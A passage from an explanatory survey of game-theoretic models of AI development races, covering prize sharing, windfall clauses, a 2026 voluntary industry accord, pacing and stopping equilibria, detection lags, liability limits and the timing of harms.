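If the size of the prize makes developers hurry, sharing it should slow them down. In Gan's contest, the total value is 6, of which the winner gets 4 and the two losers get 1 each. Giving the winner 3 and each loser 1.5, with the same contest sensitivity, halves the prize share π. Research then falls from 50 to 8 percent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. Halving κ instead gives the same results.

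Tan's model requires much more sharing. To close the suicide region, the follower's share must be at least

(1 − q)D / [I + 2(1 − q)D].

With the numbers used earlier, this share is 48 percent. A larger catastrophe pushes it closer to one half, where leading has no advantage over following. As an alternative, Tan considers requiring developers to post collateral, which they would forfeit if they deployed an unsafe system. The collateral would have to be twice each state's loss from the catastrophe, and Tan acknowledges that nobody could post that much against global ruin. A smaller amount would still shrink the suicide region.

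Sharing could take the form of a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. AI companies would promise in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such a promise to the 2013 model. If the winner donates a share t of the prize, and firms value a donation at a fraction g of the same amount in profit, the clause multiplies enmity by

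(1 − t) / (1 − t + tg).

In the earlier example, the leader is three months ahead and enmity is 1. Without a clause, it chooses a safety of 0.25, so its expected payoff is also 0.25. If firms value donations at 70 percent of profit, a promise to donate 81 percent of the prize reduces enmity to 0.25, and the leader can choose total safety. Its expected payoff triples to 0.76, although it gives most of the prize away. Its rival's expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.57, because the donations go to causes the rival also values.

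A leader far enough ahead to be completely safe without a windfall clause would gain nothing from signing one. Otherwise, firms gain most from a clause when the race is most dangerous, and they often still want to keep it once they know who is ahead. Because they still want it, their promise is more credible, but *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* notes that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The clause would take effect only once every competitor had signed, a condition meant to make signing attractive.

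A windfall clause works best at making the prize less exclusive, since money is easy to divide. It does less to reduce the harm of losing if a rival fears military or political domination. Companies that agreed to share their profits could therefore still find themselves in a race between governments.

### The White House Accord

The main agreement between AI companies in 2026 does not change the prize for winning the race. On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, under the accord each company that trains and deploys frontier models should monitor those models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor,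 and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it sets no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) pointed out. The companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

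Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it leaves each lab free to choose its pace and does not change what a lab gains by arriving early. The racing hurdle stays at 8.3 percent a month. A lab that slowed down alone would achieve little. If one of the three labs cut its research to the 0.06 percent that a common rule would set, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 57 percent. In the model, only a binding common rule, or immediate publication of all capability findings, removes the reason to hurry.

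Audits could still make the race safer by raising safety effort. If each racing lab spent 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5 percent, and all the rest on capability research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Under a common rule, that chance would be 4 percent with the same safety effort.

Gan does not model the audits, which might affect speed. If audits delayed every lab's next model by the same number of weeks, no lab would lose ground to another, and the delay would work like a common rule. But under the accord, auditors only assess whether a company's controls work, and a company that released a model before its audit was finished would face no penalty.

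## How far ahead developers look and how quickly rivals respond

The accord contains no penalty, so a company considering breaking it would mainly have to fear how its rivals would respond. Whether that fear is enough to deter it depends on how much it values its future profits and how soon its rivals would find out.

### Three meanings of short-termism

"Short-termism" can mean a high discount rate, a fixed end date or a slow response by rivals, each of which weakens the threat of retaliation in a different way.

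Return to developers A and B, who earn 50 each if both take precautions and 30 each if both skip them. A developer who skips them alone earns 60. Suppose that they now earn these amounts every year, and that each takes precautions until it sees the other skip them, then skips them for good. A developer who cheats gains 10 a year until its rival responds and loses 20 a year afterwards. If r is the discount rate and L the number of years before the rival responds, cheating does not pay as long as

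e^(−rL) ≥ 1/3, or rL ≤ 1.1.

At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the developers stay careful even if each takes 11 years to notice cheating, but at 100 percent a year they stay careful only if each notices within about 13 months. Whether they stay careful depends on the discount rate multiplied by the detection time, so faster detection can make up for impatience.

If a race has a fixed end date that both developers know, both skip precautions in the last year, when it is too late to retaliate. Cheating a year earlier therefore goes unpunished too, because both will skip precautions in the last year anyway. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first, so both skip precautions from the start, even if they value future payoffs as much as present ones and detect cheating at once.

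An uncertain end to the race discourages care much less than a known one. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, the random end works like a discount factor of 0.8 per round. With that factor and the payoffs above, developers would still take care even if rivals took four rounds to respond.

A fixed end to the race is also harmless when the problem is one of trust, because a developer with a careful rival then has no reason to cut safety, even in the final year.

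### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when patience and the fear of a rival's response are enough to make firms slow down without government help. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability A is its total past progress. The safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1.

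Firm i, with rival j, earns profit at the rate

e^(αA_i − βA_j), with α greater than β.

If α is 2 and β is 1, an extra unit of capability multiplies a firm's own profit by about 7.4 and divides its rival's by about 2.7. If both firms add a unit, each firm's profit is multiplied by about 2.7. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to add one unit of capability.

The hazard stays constant or rises as the leader moves further above the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. In the main analysis, each firm chooses its speed based only on the threshold and the two firms' current positions.

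### Racing only, pacing only, or both

In the simplest case, the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. If g is 0.5, safety advances half as fast as a racing firm.

Suppose both firms start level at the threshold. Their profits grow at a rate of 1 per unit of time if both race and 0.5 if both pace. Racing therefore adds 0.5 to the growth rate, but it also adds λ to the hazard. In general, the extra growth is (1 − g)(α − β). If λ is below this amount, both firms are better off racing, and pacing cannot last. Either firm can get at least the payoff of joint racing by racing alone, because the danger is the same whether one or both race, and a slower rival takes less of its profit.

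If λ is above 0.5, both firms would rather pace together. But if the rival will race whatever happens, its progress reduces the leader's profit whether or not the leader slows down. Slowing to the pace of safety then reduces the leader's growth by (1 − g)α, or 1, so it is worthwhile only if λ is above 1. When λ is between 0.5 and 1, a firm will therefore pace if it expects its rival to pace once they are level, and race if it expects its rival always to race.

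The payoffs below use a discount rate of 3 per unit of time and are multiples of a firm's current rate of profit. In the fourth column, the rival starts so far behind that it never catches up.

| Hazard above the threshold | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces, rival races | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.33 | Racing |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.33 | Racing or pacing |
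| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.33 | Pacing |

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may slow down and let this happen because it expects the two to pace together afterwards. Restraint that the rival can see takes the place of a binding promise. The static model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues relies instead on commitment, which can leave all the firms better off, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

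Firms may still race in the "pacing only" region. Racing in every situation is ruled out there, because a leader at the threshold would choose not to race. But when two firms are level, neither can reduce the danger alone, because a rival that keeps racing sets the frontier. In a version of the model with delayed detection, Fudenberg and Koh find that joint racing from a level start is a Nash equilibrium at any hazard.

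Firms also have to start pacing early. With a hazard of 0.7 and a discount rate of 3, two firms that are level with each other and above the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within 0.07 units of time. If it would take longer, they prefer to race permanently, because during a pause the hazard continues and their profits do not grow.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier by lowering both cutoffs, which are 0.1 and 0.2 when g is 0.9. However, it does not always remove the racing equilibrium. A racing firm moves away from safety more slowly when g is high, so racing also becomes less dangerous if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. At a discount rate of 3, unconditional racing remains an equilibrium even as g approaches 1, provided the hazard rises by less than 4 per unit of distance.

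### When patience helps

In the constant-hazard case, neither cutoff depends on the discount rate r. Joint racing is worth 1/(r − 1 + λ) and joint pacing is worth 1/(r − 0.5), so r cancels when a firm compares them. Racing raises growth and the hazard from the same moment, and both then stay constant, so a firm that cares more about the future gives more weight to both.

When the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, growth still comes immediately but the worst danger comes later, so patient firms have more reason to pace. Fudenberg and Koh use an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the rising hazard. They compare it with the same two cutoffs, 0.5 and 1.

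In one of their examples, the hazard is about 6.4 times the distance above the threshold, and at a discount rate of 3 the effective hazard is 0.9. Changing only the discount rate gives these results:

| Discount rate per unit of time | Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.26 | Pacing |
| 3 | 0.90 | Racing or pacing |
| 6 | 0.53 | Racing or pacing |
| 10 | 0.33 | Racing |

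The same technology can produce racing or pacing depending on how far ahead the firms look. At a discount rate of 3, a leader at the threshold and 0.1 units ahead of a rival that always races would earn 0.3448 by racing at once, compared with 0.3396 by pacing until the rival caught up and then racing. Slowing down would reduce the leader's payoff by only about 1.5 percent, but that is enough to keep it racing.

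Heavy discounting can also rule out cooperation that depends on past behaviour. Suppose that firms can now reward restraint and punish haste. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and

r + effective hazard > (α² + β²)/(α − β),

then joint racing is the only outcome of any equilibrium that starts with both firms level at the threshold. The right-hand side is 5 in the example. With a hazard of 0.3, a discount rate of 5 meets the condition and a discount rate of 3 does not. At 3, permanent pacing still fails, but the theorem does not rule out more complicated arrangements.

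The condition is needed because, in the model, one firm far ahead of the other can earn more than two level firms earn together, so patient firms might gain by letting one of them build up a lead. Fudenberg and Koh construct such an arrangement for a constant hazard between the two cutoffs, when r + λ is less than α. The firms take turns racing, each waiting while the other develops, and a firm that breaks the pattern sets off a permanent race. Patience helps the firms cooperate in this way, and both earn more than they would by pacing, but they go above the safety threshold to do it.

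### How long a rival may take to notice

Pacing also depends on firms seeing each other's progress. In the version with delayed detection, a firm develops an AI model internally, as frontier developers do, and deploys it after a lag L. The model earns profit, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only when it is deployed. Each firm paces as long as everything it has seen is consistent with pacing, and switches permanently to racing once it sees something inconsistent with it.

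Take a constant hazard of 0.7 and a discount rate of 3. Pacing is worth 0.4. A firm that starts racing in secret gets

(1 − e^(−2.2L))/2.2 + e^(−2.2L)/2.7.

The first term covers the time before the rival notices. Its rate of 2.2 is the discount rate plus the hazard, minus the cheating firm's growth of 2, plus the 0.5 by which a pacing rival reduces that growth. After the rival notices, it races too and reduces growth by 1 instead, which raises the rate to 2.7. Setting the whole expression equal to 0.4 gives e^(−2.2L) = 0.648, so L is 0.197, and pacing lasts only if the rival notices within about 0.20 units of time.

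At that lag, the cheating firm gets about 0.1 units of capability ahead before its rival responds. Since both firms then race at the same speed, the cheating firm keeps its lead permanently and earns about 10 percent more than it would against an equally capable rival. That gain just offsets the danger of the race it has started.

The longest lag that pacing can survive, in units of time, depends on the discount rate and the hazard:

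| Hazard above the threshold | Discount rate 1.5 | Discount rate 3 | Discount rate 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 1.41 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

At a hazard of 1 or more, developers can sustain pacing however long rivals take to notice racing, because a developer would gain nothing by racing even if its rival never noticed. Below 1, a lower discount rate does not change the cutoffs when the hazard is constant, but halving it roughly doubles the time rivals can take to notice, as in the yearly game between A and B.

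How long 0.20 units lasts depends on the length of a unit. If a unit were a year, the limit would be about ten weeks, but firms would discount the future at 300 percent a year. If firms instead discounted at 10 percent a year, the discount rate of 3 per unit would make each unit 30 years long. Rivals would then have nearly six years to notice, but even racing firms' profits would grow by only about 3 percent a year. Neither version resembles the AI industry. The choice of rates is limited because profits in the model grow forever, so their present value is finite only if the discount rate exceeds their growth rate. The lag of 0.20 illustrates the mechanism and should not serve as a deadline for regulators.

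Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by letting outsiders see their internal progress. They give the example of an evaluator such as METR working inside a company. This supports the commitment to outside evaluators that Amodei made in September, unless the hazard is below the lower cutoff. In that case, firms would race even if each could see everything the other was doing.

### Stopping for good

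In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study how far a technology advances before two competing firms have both stopped developing it. They assume that a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm that continues prolongs the danger for both and reduces the profit of a rival that has stopped.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the frontier ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. The upper limit is where two firms with equally advanced technology would stop if each assumed the other would advance no further. That assumption makes further progress look as profitable as possible, so a firm that would still stop has a strong reason to do so.

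Neither firm goes past the upper limit because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and stop too, since a firm left to race alone at that point would choose to stop. Reasoning backwards from the rival's response destroys cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed end, but here it keeps the race from going further.

The limits can still be very dangerous. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms divide a market according to how advanced they are, and better technology also makes the market worth more to a firm. When the firms are equally advanced, a small advance raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.3 through better technology and 0.5 through taking customers from the rival. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4.

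The upper limit is where the hazard reaches 0.8, after about 3.5 units of time, when the chance that disaster has already struck is 78 percent. The lower limit comes after about 1.9 units, when that chance is 44 percent. If the firms always split the market evenly, both limits would come after about 1.0 units, with a 22 percent chance of disaster. Perfect information and rational rivals therefore end this race, but competition for customers first makes it much more dangerous.

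The discount rate does not affect these limits. An advance raises all later profits by the same proportion and a disaster destroys all of them, so valuing later profits more does not tip the balance. This changes if the technology stays dangerous after development ends. In Fudenberg and Koh's first version of the paper, a firm then stops when its proportional gain in profit falls below

λ′/(r + λ),

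where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard rises with further progress. If the market is always split evenly, so that the gain is 0.3, a firm stops when the hazard reaches three times its discount rate. A patient firm stops earlier.

When competition for customers raises the gain to 0.8, the firms never stop, because the hazard grows at a rate of 0.4 and the right-hand side can therefore never exceed 0.4. A high but constant hazard would not stop them either, since stopping would not remove it. Adding the same amount of risk at every level of technology prolongs the race, because firms that are already likely to lose everything have less to protect.

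### When news of a stop travels slowly

A firm that stops cannot benefit from its rival's response until the rival finds out. Meanwhile, the firm loses ground and the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh model the delay before the rival finds out as random, with an average length of 1/ω.

Their main example has a constant hazard of 1 and a discount rate of 0.1, with α at 0.5 and β at 0.25. The hazard is so high that both firms would stop immediately if each could see the other do so. Stopping together is worth 10 times a firm's current rate of profit, and racing forever is worth only 1.18. If news is slow enough, however, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, because a firm that stopped would probably suffer the disaster before its rival responded. This happens when the average delay is longer than

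(λ − α + β)/(rα),

which is 15 units of time.

A delay of 15 is long for a race in which disaster strikes after one unit of time on average. A firm that stops has only about a 6 percent chance that its rival will notice before a disaster, but it is still just willing to stop because stopping together is worth so much more than racing. The danger from slow news depends heavily on how impatient the firms are. Raising the discount rate to 1 cuts the longest delay at which a firm will stop to 1.5.

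Above the limit, racing forever is one equilibrium among several, and the firms may still stop together. Below it, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping, though perhaps not promptly. Each would like the other to stop first, since the last to stop gains a small lead. When news travels fast enough, the frontier passes the upper limit by at most an amount roughly proportional to the average delay.

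*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms deploy AI that may be unsafe. An advantage to moving first makes firms deploy too early, and this is more likely when their technologies have more in common. But firms may also wait to learn from a rival's experiments, and then too few enter the market.

### Trust in the rival

So far, each firm has known that its rival would stop if stopping made sense. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a firm that thinks its rival might be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. They call a rival that responds to the payoffs "rational."

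If the average delay is two units of time in the same example, the outcome depends on the probability that each firm gives to the other being rational:

- Below about 9 percent, both firms race forever in every equilibrium.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may stop together at once or race forever.
- Above 17 percent, a firm would stop first if it thought its rival would otherwise race forever. Racing forever is then no longer certain, and at a probability of 50 percent, two rational firms do it at most 4.4 percent of the time.

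These requirements are low because the firms discount the future at a rate of only 0.1, which is also why they tolerate such long delays. At a rate of 1, the minimum for stopping together rises from 9 to 34 percent, and no amount of trust would make a firm stop first if it expected its rival to race until the news arrived. A rival that would never stop causes the disaster in any case, so these results concern how often rational firms race because they misjudge each other.

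Faster detection can make matters worse when trust is low. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, rational firms can still agree to stop on the same date. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3, they always race, because faster news reduces the loss from waiting and each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. If it takes less than 0.56, a firm can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow soon enough.

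If companies agree to stop on a fixed date, each has a reason to watch the others before it acts, and better monitoring strengthens that reason. Monitoring is therefore not a simple substitute for trust. The risk is smaller if the companies already trust each other or detection is nearly immediate. Amodei's remark in Davos that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach suggests that the firms may lack both.

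### Limits of the two models

Both models have two firms. Fudenberg and Koh say that the argument for the upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* extends to more firms if each firm sees immediately when another stops. They do not extend the pacing model to more firms, and a larger group would have more firms that could secretly speed up.

In the pacing model, safety improves at a rate, g, that the firms cannot change. In practice, they could fund safety research, but each might leave the work to the other because both would benefit from the results. A pause could also slow safety research if that research requires studying more capable models. Either effect would make g depend on the firms' choices, and the second would make pacing harder to sustain.

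Development has no direct cost in either model. Adding the cost of chips and electricity would make racing less attractive, at least for a firm that had not yet paid for them. Fudenberg and Koh also count only the firms' lost future profits as the harm from a disaster. A firm that had to bear part of the wider harm would have more reason to pace, so it might be more cautious than the firms in their model.

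## When the harm arrives

Making a firm bear the wider harm of a disaster would do little to discourage haste if the harm came too late for the firm to care. A developer that skips three months of testing can start selling three months sooner, while the damage may take years to appear.

### A gain now against a loss later

Suppose that cutting precautions gains a developer 1 now and adds a 15 percent chance of losing 10 after D years. The expected loss is 1.5, so a developer that valued the future as much as the present would not cut. At a discount rate r, the developer cuts once

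1.5 · e^(−rD) < 1, or D > ln(1.5)/r.

The threshold is about four years at 10 percent a year and about 13.5 years at 3 percent, the rate that labs use in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

Rivalry makes the delay more damaging. Suppose the gain of 1 comes entirely from taking customers worth 1 from a rival, and each developer suffers only from its own disaster. With a discount rate of 10 percent, developer A can expect the following payoffs.

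| | Harm comes at once | Harm comes after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cuts precautions | 0 | 0 |
| Only A cuts | −0.5 | 0.45 |
| Only B cuts | −1 | −1 |
| Both cut | −1.5 | −0.55 |

Whatever its rival does, each developer is better off taking care if the harm comes at once, but cutting safety if it comes after ten years. The delay alone therefore creates a race to the bottom, in which both developers cut safety and lose 0.55.

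### Who is left to pay

The example assumes that whoever cut the precautions will still be there when the loss occurs, but a manager may have left by then. If the manager has a 10 percent chance of leaving each year, that adds to the discount rate in the same way as a hazard rate, and the threshold falls from about four years to two.

A shareholder can also sell before the harm arrives, but this avoids the loss only if the buyer doesn't know about the danger, because an informed buyer will pay less. Buyers are more likely to be unaware of the danger when outsiders cannot see a company's internal tests.

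By the time the harm arrives, the company may have gone bankrupt for other reasons. A race makes bankruptcy more likely for the losers, so a developer that expects to fail unless it wins has little reason to fear a lawsuit ten years from now.

Even a solvent company can lose only what it has. Under limited liability, its owners can lose their investment but do not owe the rest of its debts. If the company in the example is worth 5 when the disaster strikes, it cannot pay 10. Its expected loss is 0.15 × 5 = 0.75, so it cuts precautions even if the harm is immediate. It would have to be worth at least 6.7 for an immediate harm to deter it. Damage beyond the company's value does not affect its decision, so a catastrophe that costs the public 1,000 deters it no more than one that costs 5.

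The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models and the labs in Gan's face a similar cap, since harm to outsiders costs them nothing.

Delay does not reduce the present value of the loss in one case, when the company grows as fast as the discount rate. If a company worth 10 today grows by 10 percent a year and the discount rate is also 10 percent, a 15 percent chance of losing the whole company is an expected loss of 1.5 in today's terms, however late the disaster comes. Owners who expect a fast-growing AI company to keep growing, and who intend to keep their shares, therefore have a reason to worry about distant disasters. Their loss is still capped at the value of the company, so they have no reason to worry about damage beyond that.

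*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that rules applied after the fact, particularly liability, work better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. But liability deters a developer only if somebody can still pay when the harm appears. For late or very large harms, a regulator would have to collect the money before the harm occurs, for instance by requiring insurance or taxing the risky activity.

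### When disaster strikes in the models

Race models differ in when the disaster happens, which changes how much a developer expects to lose by cutting precautions. The comparison below keeps the loss of 10 and the discount rate of 10 percent, and assumes a three-year race. The added risk is 15 percent in the first three rows. In the last row, it continues indefinitely at the third row's yearly rate of 5.4 percent.

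| When disaster strikes | Example | Expected loss, valued today |
|---|---|---|
| At the moment of winning, with an even chance of winning | Armstrong and colleagues | 0.56 |
| At the end of the race, win or lose | Han and colleagues | 1.11 |
| During the advances | *Racing to Ruin* | 1.30 |
| For as long as the dangerous system exists | *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | 3.51 |

With a gain of 1, the developer cuts precautions only in the first case. In that case, a careless developer suffers no loss from a disaster if another developer wins the race, so the expected loss from carelessness falls as the number of developers grows. With five equally capable developers, it is only 0.22 for each. Han and colleagues avoid this effect because in their model a disaster wipes out a careless developer's earnings even if another developer has won the prize.

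If the danger comes from each advance, a developer that has gone one year without precautions has faced a risk of about 5 percent and can avoid most of the remaining risk by restoring them. The developer must withdraw the system or make it safe if the danger comes from having it.

Lasting exposure has the largest expected loss in the table because the danger never ends, but a low hazard rate can make its expected loss the smallest. If the same 15 percent risk built up evenly over thirty years, the expected loss would have a present value of only 0.49, and the developer would cut precautions.

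### Waiting to learn

A developer may also have reason to be cautious because waiting can let it learn how dangerous a technology is, or how to make it safe, before it has to commit. This is the main reason for restraint in Stafford and colleagues' model, where a disaster can happen only when a state deploys the technology.

Each of the two states has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance per period of moving up a level. At level 3, the technology is completely safe and always works. A state's payoff is 0 for winning and −e for losing, where e is the enmity. A disaster gives each state −1.

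Suppose that both states are at level 2. If both wait for the safe version, each has an even chance of losing, so each expects −e/2. A state could instead deploy a weaker version now. Let a be the chance that this attempt ends the race at once, whether in victory or disaster, and δ the chance of disaster. With probability a, the state escapes the prospect of losing e/2, but it accepts a risk δ of losing 1. It therefore prefers to wait if

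δ ≥ ae/2.

For example, if e is 0.5 and a is 10 percent, a disaster risk of 2.5 percent is enough to make both states wait. Stafford and his co-authors prove that under this condition there is an equilibrium with no risk, even if one state starts ahead. The proof also requires the weaker version's risk to be low enough, the most powerful version's risk to be in a middle range, and the states to learn either slowly enough or quickly enough.

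Waiting becomes less attractive as the technology becomes safer. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3 and one state ahead, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, the trailing state can hold back. Above 20 percent, both can wait, and if the trailing state catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. A safety improvement that reduces the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely.

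Shared danger can also lead a state to deploy sooner. If it expects its rival to deploy recklessly, it may deploy first to end the race before the rival causes a disaster. This motive disappears when a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

Patience is easier in this model because it is assumed that a completely safe version eventually arrives and that a late victory is worth as much as an early one. Stafford and his co-authors relax the first assumption and find broadly similar patterns, although they acknowledge that a safe version gives states more reason to wait. The second assumption is less realistic for companies, which have to pay for chips and staff while they wait.

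In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find that waiting to adopt a new technology can be valuable even without a rival. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful. If it is, the harm begins at an unknown date, and some sectors that have already switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will ever be one.

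In the paper's main example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is harmful, and if it is, the harm takes 20 years on average to appear. By the paper's updating formula, that chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without harm and about 3 percent after 40. If the harm appeared, half of the sectors that had switched would be unable to switch back, and the damage in each sector would be between one and five times its output. Under these assumptions, a planner acting for society would spread adoption over about 40 years if the new technology improved by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent. If the new one improved by 3.8 percent a year, adoption would take almost 60 years.

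A better technology should therefore spread more slowly, because the damage grows with its capabilities. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the present, so a short delay matters less. The 60-year figure is an extreme case because growth of 3.8 percent is just below the 4 percent discount rate, so distant damage counts almost as much as present damage.

The case for waiting depends on several conditions. If every sector could switch back, a planner would adopt the new technology as soon as it produced more than the old one. If the damage were smaller than the technology's output, faster growth would speed up adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same rate no matter how many sectors have adopted the technology. If people learned about the dangers mainly by using it, trying it early in a few sectors might be better than waiting.

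In this model, private firms do not wait long enough because they bear only part of the damage. By the same equations, with the slower growth rate, a planner would wait about 40 years in a sector where the damage would be four times output, while a firm that bore half the damage would wait about 29 years. This is the closest the model comes to limited liability, which would cap each firm's loss rather than assign it a share of the damage.

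A tax on using the technology, charged before any disaster, could correct the firm's decision. In that sector, the tax would start at about 71 percent of the new technology's output and fall as confidence grew. Since the firm would pay in advance, it could not avoid paying by going bankrupt. But the regulator would have to know how much harm each sector might do. A single tax rate would not be enough if the most harmful uses were the ones firms had least reason to avoid, such as profitable disinformation on social media.

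### Whether slowing down reduces the danger

A developer that slows down gains time to learn but may spend longer in danger. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) examines this trade-off for technological development as a whole, and how its speed affects the total risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

If the hazard depends only on the current level of technology, A, the cumulative hazard is

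∫ δ(A)/(dA/dt) dA,

where δ(A) is the hazard rate at that level and dA/dt is the speed of progress. Moving twice as fast through a dangerous stage halves the hazard accumulated there. For example, if the hazard is 1 percent a year during a stage that lasts 50 years, the chance of catastrophe is 39 percent. At double speed, it is 22 percent. A society that stopped in the middle of that stage would face the 1 percent forever, so a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

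Speed helps only if the yearly risk of catastrophe will later fall. If it never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration makes no difference. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the risk to fall because richer societies are willing to spend more on safety. In their simulation, the present risk is 0.1 percent a year and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

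*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that delaying AI would also leave the world exposed for longer to other dangers, such as asteroid strikes, that a well-controlled superintelligence might be able to prevent.

Step hazard, the risk that comes with each advance, does not grow with waiting, so slowing down leaves the total unchanged unless speed changes how dangerous each advance is. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard per unit of time is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. Without any policy response, doubling the speed multiplies the cumulative hazard by 2^(ζ − 1). The total stays the same if ζ is 1, doubles if ζ is 2, and falls by about 29 percent if ζ is 0.5.

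The argument for speed under state hazard also assumes that everything relevant to safety speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which some protections improve as time passes, however fast technology advances. The hazard is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is time. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and catastrophe is certain.

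The safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model also rises over time, so slowing down can help even though all the hazard comes from having the system. Stopping is fatal in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model because nothing makes the existing technology safer.

Proposals for pacing AI resemble the counterexample more than the basic model, since they would slow capability research while safety research continued. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that slowing down could reduce risk if policy failed badly enough for long enough. A race to the bottom might be such a failure, because developers choose their precautions in their own interest. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results are a stronger argument against a permanent halt than against pacing. In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the least risky growth rate is typically positive and may easily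 be high.

### State hazard in Gan's calibration

In Gan's main calculation, state and step hazard each contribute half of the danger at full speed. The larger the share of state hazard, the less a month of delay is worth. The first small slowdown from full speed removes more than 9 percent of hazard per month of delay if state hazard is a quarter of the total, 8.3 percent if it is half, and about 7 percent if it is three quarters. (Gan adjusts the speed of safety learning in each case so that a twelve-month pause at the start still reduces the risk by the same amount.)

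When state hazard exceeds about 0.79 of total hazard, the race can no longer be calibrated to a research share of 50 percent, because no contest sensitivity makes labs settle there. The same is true of very short takeoffs. At the original sensitivity, the labs' research share reaches the 95 percent limit.

In the extreme case, all the danger is state hazard, and that hazard is the same at every level of capability. Delay then always adds risk, even though safety knowledge keeps growing, because only finishing ends the danger.

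This result depends on Gan's assumption that the danger ends when AI surpasses top experts in every field, for example because such an AI, if still under control, could help align its successors. If the finished system remained dangerous, reaching it sooner would not end the danger, and a month of delay would mean a month with a less capable system instead, which would usually be safer. The value of a pause therefore depends partly on what happens after the race, which few race models include.

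### Harms without a date

Some harms build up gradually, without any single event that anyone would call a disaster. For example, people might hand over more and more decisions in companies, courts and governments to AI systems until they could no longer take those decisions back. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) calls this kind of risk accumulative, as opposed to decisive.

Most race models cannot represent harm that grows over time, because they treat disaster as an event that either happens or does not. A rising hazard rate does not solve this problem, since it only increases the chance of a sudden disaster.

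*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) comes closer with a model of "mounting" extinction risk, which builds up while AI makes the economy richer. A social planner decides whether to accept AI given this risk. If extra consumption loses its value quickly as people get richer, the planner tolerates very little risk, however fast the economy would grow. If it loses its value more slowly, the planner tolerates much more risk, especially when growth is fast. Impatience has mixed effects because it reduces the weight the planner gives to both future extinction and future wealth. The model has no competing developers, though, and extinction is still a sudden event.

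Acemoglu and Lensman's model includes lasting damage, but the damage starts on a particular date. They intend it to cover harms such as mass unemployment and disinformation that weakens democracy. They give the example of schools that cannot stop using language models after it becomes clear that these harm learning.

Suppose that the harm in the earlier example is gradual, so that a developer that cuts precautions loses 0.01 in the first year, 0.02 in the second, and so on. The losses add up to about 50 over a century, but at a discount rate of 10 percent they are worth only about 1 today, no more than the immediate gain. The public would also bear most of the harm from a slow loss of human control, so the developer would count even less of it.

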